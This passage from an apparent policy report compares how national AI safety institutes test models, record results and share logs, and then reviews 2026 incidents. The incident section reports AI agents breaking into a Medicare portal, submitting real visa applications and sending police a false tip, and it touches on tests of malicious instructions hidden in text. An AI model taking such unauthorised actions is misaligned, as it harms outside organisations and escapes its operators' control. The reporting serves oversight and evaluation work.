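The EU rules and the Hiroshima framework overlap only in part. The French research centre CeSIA compared them in June 2026 and found that 80% of the framework's questions concern matters the EU rules also cover. Of those questions, 58% have strong or partial alignment, according to OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. That is about 46% of all the questions, so a company couldn't rely on its EU paperwork for a closely matching answer to more than half of them, though it could still reuse much of the underlying evidence. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that companies often cite European law in their Hiroshima reports as an influence on how they govern AI. This shows that they pay attention to the law, but not that they give other countries the same documents.

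The prediction of divergence fits confidential documents better than public ones. The EU's AI Office receives samples of outputs and security details that California doesn't require and that no developer would want to publish in full. An institute in Canada or Kenya sees only the public card unless the developer or the Commission agrees to share more. This gap could widen if companies that already give the AI Office a detailed private account publish less, particularly now that a misleading public statement can bring a penalty in California. Outsiders can't easily check whether this is happening, because they can't compare the private and public versions.

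Reuse also doesn't produce a common format across companies, and the public record has split more by company than by country. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI treats three models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, a level defined in its own Preparedness Framework. Anthropic assesses its models against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has different thresholds. Officials in any country can read both companies' cards, but they can't tell from the ratings alone which company's model is more dangerous.

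This kind of split should be easier to repair than one between statutes. The leading developers could agree to open every system card with the same short table, giving the exact model version, the date of the last correction, the number of attempts per task and the access outside evaluators had. Each could keep its own risk scale and the rest of its card, and no legislature would have to change a law. Developers have had little reason to agree on a table, since it would make it easier to see whose testing was weakest. California or the EU could require one, and because the developers already publish one card worldwide, every other country would get the table too.

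## Joint tests by the national institutes

Officials who can't compare developers' own results can have a national institute retest the models. This helps other countries only if a second institute would get much the same result. Members of the Network have tested the same models together several times since 2024, mainly to compare methods. These joint tests are the most direct evidence on whether an evaluation result means the same thing in two countries.

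### The pilot of November 2024

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the three institutes used public tests, some probably too easy for the model, because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama.

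One test, GSM8K, consists of primary-school maths problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The model answered 96.4% of the problems correctly in the US institute's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 89.9% in Singapore's.

The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on response length. For example, software that looks for a number after the words "the answer is" will mark a correct answer like "so she has 18 eggs left" as wrong. After the teams corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

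On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. Britain gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3 on a scale that gives credit for partly correct answers. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, tuned its instructions to the test, and got 82.7. No institute had made a mistake, but if one country's institute always tunes its prompts and another's never does, the first will keep rating models as more capable.

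Only the US institute ran the third test, which covered fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, so the test itself may have widened the gap.

### Ten languages

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented an early account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), at a meeting in Paris that February, and the full report followed in June. According to Vij, Chua and colleagues' *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the institutes took about 700 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. They translated all or some of these into nine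 languages, including French and Telugu.

Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable. Staff at the institutes then judged the same responses, with each institute taking one to three languages. By the human judgements, one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, but the report doesn't identify which model got which score.

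The judge model was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge accepted because of the warning. If two institutes had tested in different languages and relied on this judge, its errors could have caused part of any gap between their scores.

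National law also affected the results. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, was meant to elicit copyright infringement, but the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. The prompt would still have been a fair test in Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, so institutes in the two countries could correctly give the same response opposite grades.

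### Tests of agents

The Network published its third exercise on 17 July 2025, to accompany a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Singapore led one of its two strands, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026).

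For the first strand, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Human reviewers passed the better agent on 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 14% to 35%. Refusing counted as a pass on malicious tasks but a failure on ordinary ones. The overall pass rate therefore reflects both caution and competence, and the French contributors found it extremely difficult to interpret.

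Even within this one report, institutes gave different figures for what appear to be the same runs. Canada's chapter lists the better agent's overall pass rate in English as 57.1%, while France's lists it as 60%. One institute may have left out tasks that reviewers had marked as impossible to assess.

Translation was harder than in the previous exercise because the institutes had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the tasks. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. In Farsi, the weaker agent scored 8 points higher than in English on protecting sensitive information. The Canadian reviewers suspected that the agent scored higher because it was worse at following malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text, and they expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

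Two judge models also graded the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the reviewers, so no single correction across languages could make either judge's scores match the human ones.

In the cybersecurity strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two downloadable models, called E and F in the report, on two sets of hacking exercises. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered Model E's success rate but not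 Model F's. The choice of exercises mattered most, since Model E solved about two thirds of one set and a tenth of the other.

Small differences in settings may not matter much for institutes that start from shared software and a shared baseline. But Seah and colleagues warn that a low token limit could limit the performance of more capable models.

On 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so the results would have depended on how an institute counted attempts, as they did for the two invented regulators in the first section.

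Some failures came from mistakes in the tests. One task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file's real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A schema check would not have caught this mistake, or the one in the report's summary of findings, which swaps the two models' reactions to temperature.

Neither this report nor the one on languages names the United States among the participants. The reports list nine participants, but the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries. The cybersecurity teams did use a version of one set of exercises that the US institute had built.

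### Korea and Singapore test separately

In the language and fraud tests, Singapore's institute had run the main tests for everyone. Korea and Singapore later each built their own test system and ran the same scenarios on it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives the first results, from eleven scenarios such as handling a refund or preparing for a new employee's arrival. The best of three models did everything correctly and safely in 39% of Singapore's runs but 8% of Korea's, though both institutes ranked the models in the same order. The Singapore institute attributes the gap in success rates to differences in the set-up and in the software connecting each model to its tools.

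The weakest model's safety scores are closer, but anyone who saw only those scores would wrongly conclude that the institutes had observed much the same behaviour. The model met 63.5% of the applicable safety conditions in Singapore and 59.6% in Korea. The institutes left out conditions that never came into play, such as a ban on leaking a password by email when the agent sent no email. These made up 26% of all conditions in Singapore and 82% in Korea, where the model rarely got far enough to do any harm.

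*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) covers twelve scenarios, six from each institute. Both institutes used the same scoring criteria and judge model. The table gives the share of runs that were fully correct and fully safe.

| Model | Singapore's scenarios, run by Singapore | Singapore's scenarios, run by Korea | Korea's scenarios, run by Singapore | Korea's scenarios, run by Korea |
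|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two figures are within five percentage points of each other. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where Singapore judged far more of the runs fully correct than Korea did. The institutes nearly agreed on safety there, with Singapore finding every run fully safe and Korea 98.3% of them. Most of the gaps are much smaller than in January, but better alignment of the institutes' methods may not be the reason, because they had changed the models as well as refined the tests.

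Several differences remained. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. Singapore's simulated customer talked to the agent directly, while in Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask the customer anything. Baek and colleagues kept such differences deliberately to see the same problem under different conditions. The results may therefore exaggerate how much two institutes would differ if they tried to match each other, but they are a fair guide to what happens when institutes develop their systems independently.

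### Which differences a better record could repair

A shared format would have helped much more with some of these discrepancies than with others. The last column is a judgement about what a second institute could do with a complete log.

| Cause | Largest or clearest case | What a complete log would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting answers | Part of Singapore's 6.3-point correction in maths | Rescoring the saved responses |
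| Length limits | The rest of that correction | Spotting cut-off answers, but not completing them |
| Prompts | 9.4 points between Britain and the US in reading | Explaining the gap, but not removing it |
| Judge models | Disagreement with people on up to 41% of tasks | Grading the saved responses again |
| Translation | Tools that failed in Farsi | Finding the fault, then running the task again |
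| Test systems | 58.3% against 35.0% for Model B | Tracing part of the gap |

Scoring errors are the easiest to fix because the model's responses already exist. A second institute can apply its own grader to them without access to the model. If the first institute used a different prompt or test system, the second has to run the test again. That may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model or allowed only one government to test it.

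The institutes also worked in unusually favourable conditions. They mostly chose models that anyone could download or use through a commercial service, so access was easy and they could discuss transcripts freely. No developer's right to sell a model depended on the results. The participants wanted to agree, and Singapore's team could raise its maths score by six points without embarrassment. But when the US institute assesses a Chinese model, the Chinese developer and the American government both have a stake in the result. The joint exercises can't show whether two institutes would exchange code and logs in such a case, or whether either would correct its score afterwards.

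### The guidance of July 2026

The Network turned some of this experience into its first agreed guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for private and other outside evaluators who use existing tests that software or another model can grade. It asks them to record:

- the model's version, the company that served it and whether its safeguards were on
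- the exact version of the test and its code
- prompts, temperature, reasoning effort and other settings
- the number of attempts at each question and how they combined them into a score
- full logs of the tested model and of any judge model
- what they changed while developing the test, why, and what effect it had
- the uncertainty of the final result

The pilot's three teams would have found their differences sooner with such a record. Under the guidance, evaluators should also check judge models against human grades on a representative sample, a step the language exercise had shown to be necessary.

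The guidance says evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders when they compare models, because otherwise differences in scores may come from the graders. But identical prompts aren't always fair. One model may do well with a short instruction while another needs a detailed one, so giving both the short instruction would underestimate the second. Evaluators should adapt the prompt to each model if they want to know the most it can do, but hold everything else constant if they want to compare prompts or settings. The British and American reading scores for Llama in the pilot, 73.3 and 82.7, measure different things. A shared format therefore needs a field for a test's purpose as well as its settings.

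One recommendation could even make results harder to compare. The guidance says evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on one part of a test and report the score on another, so that they don't tune the prompt to the questions they report on. It suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score. If two institutes split a 100-question test independently, each might report on 25 questions, and most of those would differ. For a model that answers half the questions correctly, a sample of 25 has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the two scores could easily differ by that much by chance. The institutes could avoid this by agreeing on the split in advance, but the guidance only asks evaluators to document it.

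Much of the framework comes from the United States. The Network says the framework builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which NIST issued in 2026 as an initial public draft. The framework takes three principles of test design from that draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. It also refers readers to the draft for more detail at nearly every stage. Other members supplied material, including British advice on getting a model to show its full abilities and a Singaporean guide to testing applications.

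Because the members started from NIST's draft rather than ten rival ones, they should have avoided the kind of delay Simcoe found in internet standards. Using NIST's text also gives the US institute some of the influence it wants over international standards. But NIST could still revise its draft, which would leave the Network's guidance pointing to an outdated version.

The guidance does not cover tests of agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, although the Network notes that many of the recommended practices also apply to agents. Of the three joint exercises, only the pilot falls clearly within the guidance's scope. UK AISI reports that the members will give particular attention to agents next.

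It also doesn't define a file format. It names two evaluation harnesses, Inspect and Moonshot, as examples of software that keeps suitable logs, but it doesn't specify field names, units or which fields are compulsory. Two evaluators could follow every recommendation and still be unable to load each other's files without a converter. The Network also doesn't say which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritize, so small institutes may follow different parts of the advice.

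### What evaluators should withhold

The guidance tells evaluators to keep full logs but does not tell them to share those logs. Logs from tests for dangerous abilities may contain information that the institutes want to keep from spreading. A log from a bioweapons test could include an answer that would help someone make a weapon, and one from a hacking test could describe a working attack.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute addressed this problem in a paper of 8 July 2026, *What information should AI evaluators share?* It recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, document its method and data, specify the exact model and settings, and report uncertainty and limitations. They should also practise "selective disclosure", withholding details that could help someone misuse a model or spoil the test. According to UK AISI's summary, such details include datasets on chemical, biological,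 radiological, nuclear or cyber threats, and methods of getting around a model's safeguards. Keeping test questions secret also protects future results, because developers could train models on published questions, deliberately or not, which would raise scores without any real improvement.

Thurnherr applies similar reasoning to governments in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). Britain and the United States both host leading AI companies, and Thurnherr argues that their institutes would serve their own interests by sharing some categories of information with the Network, withholding others and deciding the rest case by case. Other members could then receive records in a common format with the most important fields blank.

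A developer may also not want to reveal how its model works, and an evaluator may not want the developer to see its questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that effective outside testing has to protect both sides' information, and that current methods fall short, particularly in protecting evaluators.

Secrecy is probably a bigger barrier than format to joint tests of the most dangerous abilities. The pilot's teams found out why their maths scores differed by reading one another's code and transcripts. If the test had concerned nerve agents, they might have been unable to share either, whatever format they used. Tests of maths, reading or ordinary office work involve much less that needs to be kept secret, so differences in method are the larger obstacle.

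An institute can safely share some details of even a secret test, such as the response limit, the number of attempts and the share of conditions that never came into play, because they reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. An official who had seen those last figures would have known not to treat Korea's and Singapore's safety scores for the weakest model as equivalent. A common format could make such fields compulsory and let an institute mark the rest as withheld, with a reason and the name of the office that holds them. A foreign institute with the right clearance would then know what to ask for.

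## Software and file formats for evaluation results

The Network's guidance specifies what evaluators should record but not the file format. Each evaluation harness, the software that runs the tests, already produces logs in its own format. If most institutes choose the same harness, they will share a format without negotiating one.

### Inspect

UK AISI released Inspect, its evaluation harness, as free software in May 2024. Inspect has three main parts. A dataset contains questions or tasks with their expected answers, solvers put each question or task to the model and can add prompts or tools, and scorers grade the responses.

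Inspect writes a log for every test it runs, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. The log records the test, the model, the settings, the overall results and any errors. It also includes every question with the model's response, the expected answer and the score. Inspect stores all this as JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read, and by default compresses it to about an eighth of the size. A single command prints the log's schema, so an institute in another country can write a converter without British help.

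The software also records corrections. If someone changes a score because a grader marked a right answer wrong, the log keeps the original score along with the editor's name and reason. Another command extracts a run's settings from its log so that a second institute can repeat the run. With a shared tool like this, the three teams in the 2024 pilot could have copied one another's response limits at the start instead of discovering the differences afterwards.

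Rescoring or rerunning a foreign log can run code that the log names, though reading it doesn't. UK AISI advises users to rescore or rerun only logs they trust. An institute can probably accept the risk when the log comes from an ally. If it comes from a rival government or a company under investigation, the institute would need an isolated computer or its own grader.

The best evidence that Inspect has spread beyond Britain comes from the United States. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes Inspect as the framework the US institute uses to run evaluations, even though the institute wants American dominance of international standards. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* adds that the independent evaluator METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect and that Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, dropped its own framework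 after a three-month trial. More than 240 people have contributed code, and a companion project offers over 200 ready-made tests. Other government institutions have adopted Inspect, but the announcement doesn't name them or say how many belong to the Network.

Other tools now build on these logs, which makes Inspect more useful to its users. Transluce, for example, provides software that imports Inspect logs into Docent, a log analysis tool. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide whose contributors include staff of the British and American institutes and METR, uses an Inspect-compatible tool for its examples. According to the guide, the field still has no standard approach to analysing logs.

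Using the same harness doesn't guarantee the same scores. In April 2026 CAISI, the US institute, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with an agent built into Inspect. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, token limits and the software around the model.

### Moonshot

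Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed Moonshot mainly for companies that build applications on language models. A bank might use it to check whether its customer-service chatbot reveals account details. The AI Verify Foundation publishes the documentation, in which a "recipe" combines test questions with prompt templates and a scoring method, a "cookbook" contains one or more recipes, and a "connector" links the tests to a model.

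Moonshot also writes its results as JSON, but its fields differ from Inspect's, so an institute would need a converter to combine the two. Users can download the detailed file or a report, and the application gets an overall rating from A to E, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. The rating may be enough for a manager, but a foreign institute couldn't work out the underlying scores from it. Companies can also feed the results into Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework to produce a summary for internal compliance.

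The tests follow IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines. IMDA drew on tests by more than 30 companies and consulted over 60. This gives Moonshot a likely group of users in Singapore, but most of them do not test frontier models for governments. The two harnesses could coexist for years, as SNMP and CMIP did, because few people need both.

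### Every Eval Ever, block by block

Institutes could keep using different harnesses if they could convert their results to a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a schema for results from any source, along with converters and a public database. The project grew out of a 2024 workshop and involves researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

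Each record has five blocks and describes one test run of one model. The table shows how a simplified record might look for an invented model, Alder 3, which solved 10 of 50 computer-security tasks.

| Block | Some of its fields | Entry for Alder 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Origin of the result; evaluator's relationship to the developer | A test run; independent |
| Model | Developer and model name; where the model ran | example-lab/alder-3; the developer's online service |
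| Settings | Temperature; attempts per task; time limit | 0.7; 1; two hours |
| Results | Score; whether lower is better; standard error | 0.20; no; 0.06 |
| Single answers | Task; score; transcript | Task 17; 0; all messages and tool calls |

The source block records whether a result came directly from a test or was copied from a paper or leaderboard, and whether the developer tested its own model. The results block records whether higher or lower scores are better. Without that information, readers could easily misread a score of 0.31, which is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on most coding tests.

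Individual answers go in a separate, optional file. Each entry can include how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text, which would have made it easier to find one cause of the differing maths scores in the pilot.

Much of the record is optional, including all of the settings. It must identify the source, the testing software and the model, and each result needs a test name, a score and an explanation of the scale. Regulator A from the first section, which counted one attempt, and Regulator B, which counted ten, could therefore both submit valid records without revealing the difference.

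Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude many existing results. If the temperature is unknown, their format marks it as missing instead of filling in a usual value, and researchers who need the temperature can filter the record out. FIRE, the financial incident format, is stricter, but it was designed for banks that regulators can compel to answer. Batzner and colleagues rely on voluntary contributions, so they have to accept what people offer.

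The database also handles errors better than a web page does. Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record, so they add a corrected one, and the old record then links to it. An authority that had saved the first version could follow that link, which it couldn't do with a system card that the developer had replaced without notice.

### Converters and a dangerous zero

The project supplies converters for Inspect and two other widely used harnesses, Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness. Contributors have added converters for public leaderboards, but Batzner and colleagues don't describe one for Moonshot. If everyone reads the common format, 31 formats need only 31 converters, whereas translating directly between every pair would require 930.

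A converter has to gather data from several places as well as rename fields. The Inspect converter takes the scores and starting time from different parts of the log and cleans up model names, which differ between services that supply the same model. The HELM converter assembles a record from at least four files, and if the optional file of overall statistics is missing, the record may contain no overall score.

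The converter for lm-eval-harness gives any answer without a numerical score a 0 and marks it as incorrect. In a maths test, this would make the model look slightly worse than it is. In a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, it would make the model look safer than the evidence shows. An institute using the converter for such tests would need to change this rule so that missing scores stay missing.

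### What the public data reveal

By May 2026 the database held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 harnesses and other reporting formats. The number of distinct models is probably smaller, because the project's list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

The inference platform (the service that ran the model) is missing or marked unknown in 98% of the results. This figure overstates the problem for institutes, because 71% of the results came from one contributor, alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. Papers often omit such details, which a harness can log automatically. When Batzner and colleagues weighted the 31 formats equally, this field was completed 27% of the time on average, compared with 23% for temperature and 30% for the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate.

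Missing details matter because different software can produce very different scores for the same model. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 with HELM and 48.8 with lm-eval-harness on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. According to IBM Research, researchers at Hugging Face had to investigate at length before they traced the difference to the software. The database keeps both scores as valid records and names the software used for each.

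Newer tests of agents show even larger differences. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 42.2% in another agent program, CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code and 51.1% in CORE-Agent. An official would therefore rank the two models in opposite orders depending on the program, and could not explain the reversal if the record did not say which program was used.

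Software tools can use the same name for measures they calculate differently. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some tools count N in tokens and others in words. For Llama-2-7B, the same error gives a perplexity of 5.47 by token and 8.79 by word, because the text has fewer words than tokens.

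### Repeating fourteen benchmarks

Batzner and colleagues tested whether the common format could help explain such gaps by rerunning three small, older models on fourteen HELM benchmarks. They converted both the official results and their own into the format and compared the scores question by question. Most scores agreed closely, and the exceptions had quite different causes.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched. The test uses a temperature of 1, so a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent runs get the same score with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p were 4% for every question, two runs on identical software would agree about 92% of the time. A gap of this size between two institutes' records may therefore be due to chance alone.

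In another benchmark, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item, the official and repeated tests used completely different questions. Both had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers, but a newer version of a data-handling library had reordered the products, so the random selection picked different pairs. Software that matched questions by number would have compared answers to different questions without showing an error. The common format avoided this by giving each question a fingerprint, a code calculated from the text of the question and its expected answer.

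The largest discrepancy among the comparable results came from Pythia-6.9B on a reasoning test. The official record contained only empty answers, all scored zero, because the model began every answer with a line break, which the test treated as the signal to stop. The official run had apparently used a commercial service, while the repeat used local software. The common record showed that the answers were empty, but the team had to consult HELM's original files to find out why. Institutes that exchange converted records should therefore also keep the original logs.

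### Evaluation Cards

A database of such records is hard for non-specialists to use. The Evaluation Cards tool combines the records with benchmark descriptions and model information, and it maps variants of a model's name, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", to a stable name. It presents the result in one view for researchers and another for policy staff.

Each score on a card has a path with five levels: the family of related tests, any composite index, the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the measure. *Evaluation Cards* gives the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH. The path shows that this is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one version of the test, so an official would know not to compare it with a score on all of MATH.

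The cards also flag missing settings, gaps in the documentation, who produced the score, and whether sources disagree. When the team applied them to the public data, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. That last figure covers a small and perhaps unusual group of popular tests, but it suggests that a second evaluator is worth having.

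A card can warn an official that two scores may not be comparable. It can't supply the settings that neither evaluator wrote down.

### Regulators and standards bodies

The laws on developers' documents mostly require free text, so they give little reason yet to adopt these formats. A developer could take the random samples for the EU's Model Report from an Inspect log, but the report doesn't have to follow the log's structure. The US institute's use of a British harness is so far a stronger form of acceptance than anything in these laws or the Network's guidance.

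Formal standards bodies have worked mostly on broader questions. In 2022, the international committee for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, published a specification for measuring the performance of classification models (ISO/IEC TS 4213). By 2025 it was also developing a series on testing AI systems (ISO/IEC 42119) and a standard on AI system logging (ISO/IEC 24970). Logs of a system in everyday use share some fields with evaluation logs, such as the time and the model version, but do not need others, such as the expected answer to a test question.

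The European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is writing standards to support the AI Act, but the Commission's request concerned high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models. A European standard could still become influential, because a company that follows one the EU has formally recognised is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. If the committee ever standardises evaluation records, it could start from a format that existing software produces. A new format would have to displace software that testers already use, as the OSI networking protocols had to.

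### Could software settle the format first?

Inspect has several of the advantages that helped internet protocols succeed. It is free, and a tester benefits from its ready-made tests on the first day, even if no other institute uses it. An institute can also try it on one test while keeping its old system for the rest. Converters make it easier for institutes to choose different software. Sharing results also saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the tests in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, with the lower figure unlikely.

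A common format could also be adopted too early. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that the variety of tools and formats is useful for now because it guards against settling on an inferior approach, although logs need to work across tools. Inspect's format is still changing. A recent version stores long logs much more compactly, and users of Inspect's companion analysis tool need an up-to-date version of that tool to read them. Because Inspect is open source, a government that disliked a change could keep its own version, but that would create a second format.

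The more serious objection is that the public data contain little information about the tests governments care about most. The most common benchmarks in the database test skills such as answering science questions, doing maths and following instructions, and institutes have reason to keep tests of dangerous abilities secret.

Institutes can use the same software and still keep their work secret. The US institute used Inspect's agent for PortBench, an unpublished programming test that it built itself. The British and American institutes tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on both public and private benchmarks, according to CAISI. By default, Inspect saves its logs on the tester's own computer, so an institute can adopt a common format without having to share anything.

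Keeping test questions secret does prevent independent checking. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI, using tests that included non-public ones, judged it about eight months behind the frontier. Neither DeepSeek nor a third country can repeat PortBench without the questions, however well the log is organised.

The Every Eval Ever schema would at least let institutes share part of a secret result. It accepts private datasets and stores individual answers in a separate file, which an institute could withhold while still sending fingerprints of its questions. Two institutes that already held the same secret test could then confirm that they had used identical questions without sending the text across a border.

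## How governments learned of AI incidents in 2026

Testing software logs every run automatically, but an incident is reported only if someone notices it and decides to tell an outsider. Five cases from 2026 have dates precise enough to estimate how long noticing and reporting took, and how much of that time a common report format could have saved. All five involved AI agents in tests or internal work, not customer products.

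| Event | Occurred | Found | Who heard, when and how | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September, by email to a public tip-off address | 24 September |
| Anthropic model submits US visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | State Department, 8 October, directly from the company | 9 October |
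| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | Philadelphia police, 7 October, directly from the company | 9 October |
| Agents act against outsiders in a UK AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | The institute's own staff, through a security alert; GitHub before publication | 4 August |
| Agents in a Trajectory Labs test target Epoch AI's website | October | During the test | Epoch AI, before publication; no regulator required a report | 13 November |

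### The Medicare portal

The agent that breached the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November at a senator's request. Early on 19 June, the agent failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved both public and non-public data, though OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

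OpenAI discovered the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company waited at least 29 days to tell Australia, then emailed an address where Services Australia takes cybersecurity tips from the public at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The email described what the model had done and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. The agency noticed it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox on the afternoon of 11 September.

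Services Australia's security staff began validating the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. In May the Australian institute had agreed with its British counterpart to share research findings, according to UK AISI, but such an agreement doesn't help with an incident neither institute has heard about.

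The breach became public on 24 September, Australian time, in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) and other reports. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Any government that hadn't heard about the breach privately could have learned of it from that speech, more than three months after it happened. The released messages also show that government staff had worried OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready.

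### Visa forms and a false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic described several kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. Its report named no organisations and limited the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public can identify two of the cases because the recipients came forward.

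One recipient was the US State Department. According to Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026), an official there said that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The department processed none of them. Hoefer explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead.

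The other recipient was the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a site that collects tips about unsolved murders, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). It submitted a tip implying that it might know something about one of the killings. The tip was marked as spam, and no one forwarded it to the police. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

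For weeks, the police had the tip in their website's records and the State Department had the applications, but apparently nothing in them showed that an AI model had written them. Only the developer could discover this, and it had to search its own logs to do so.

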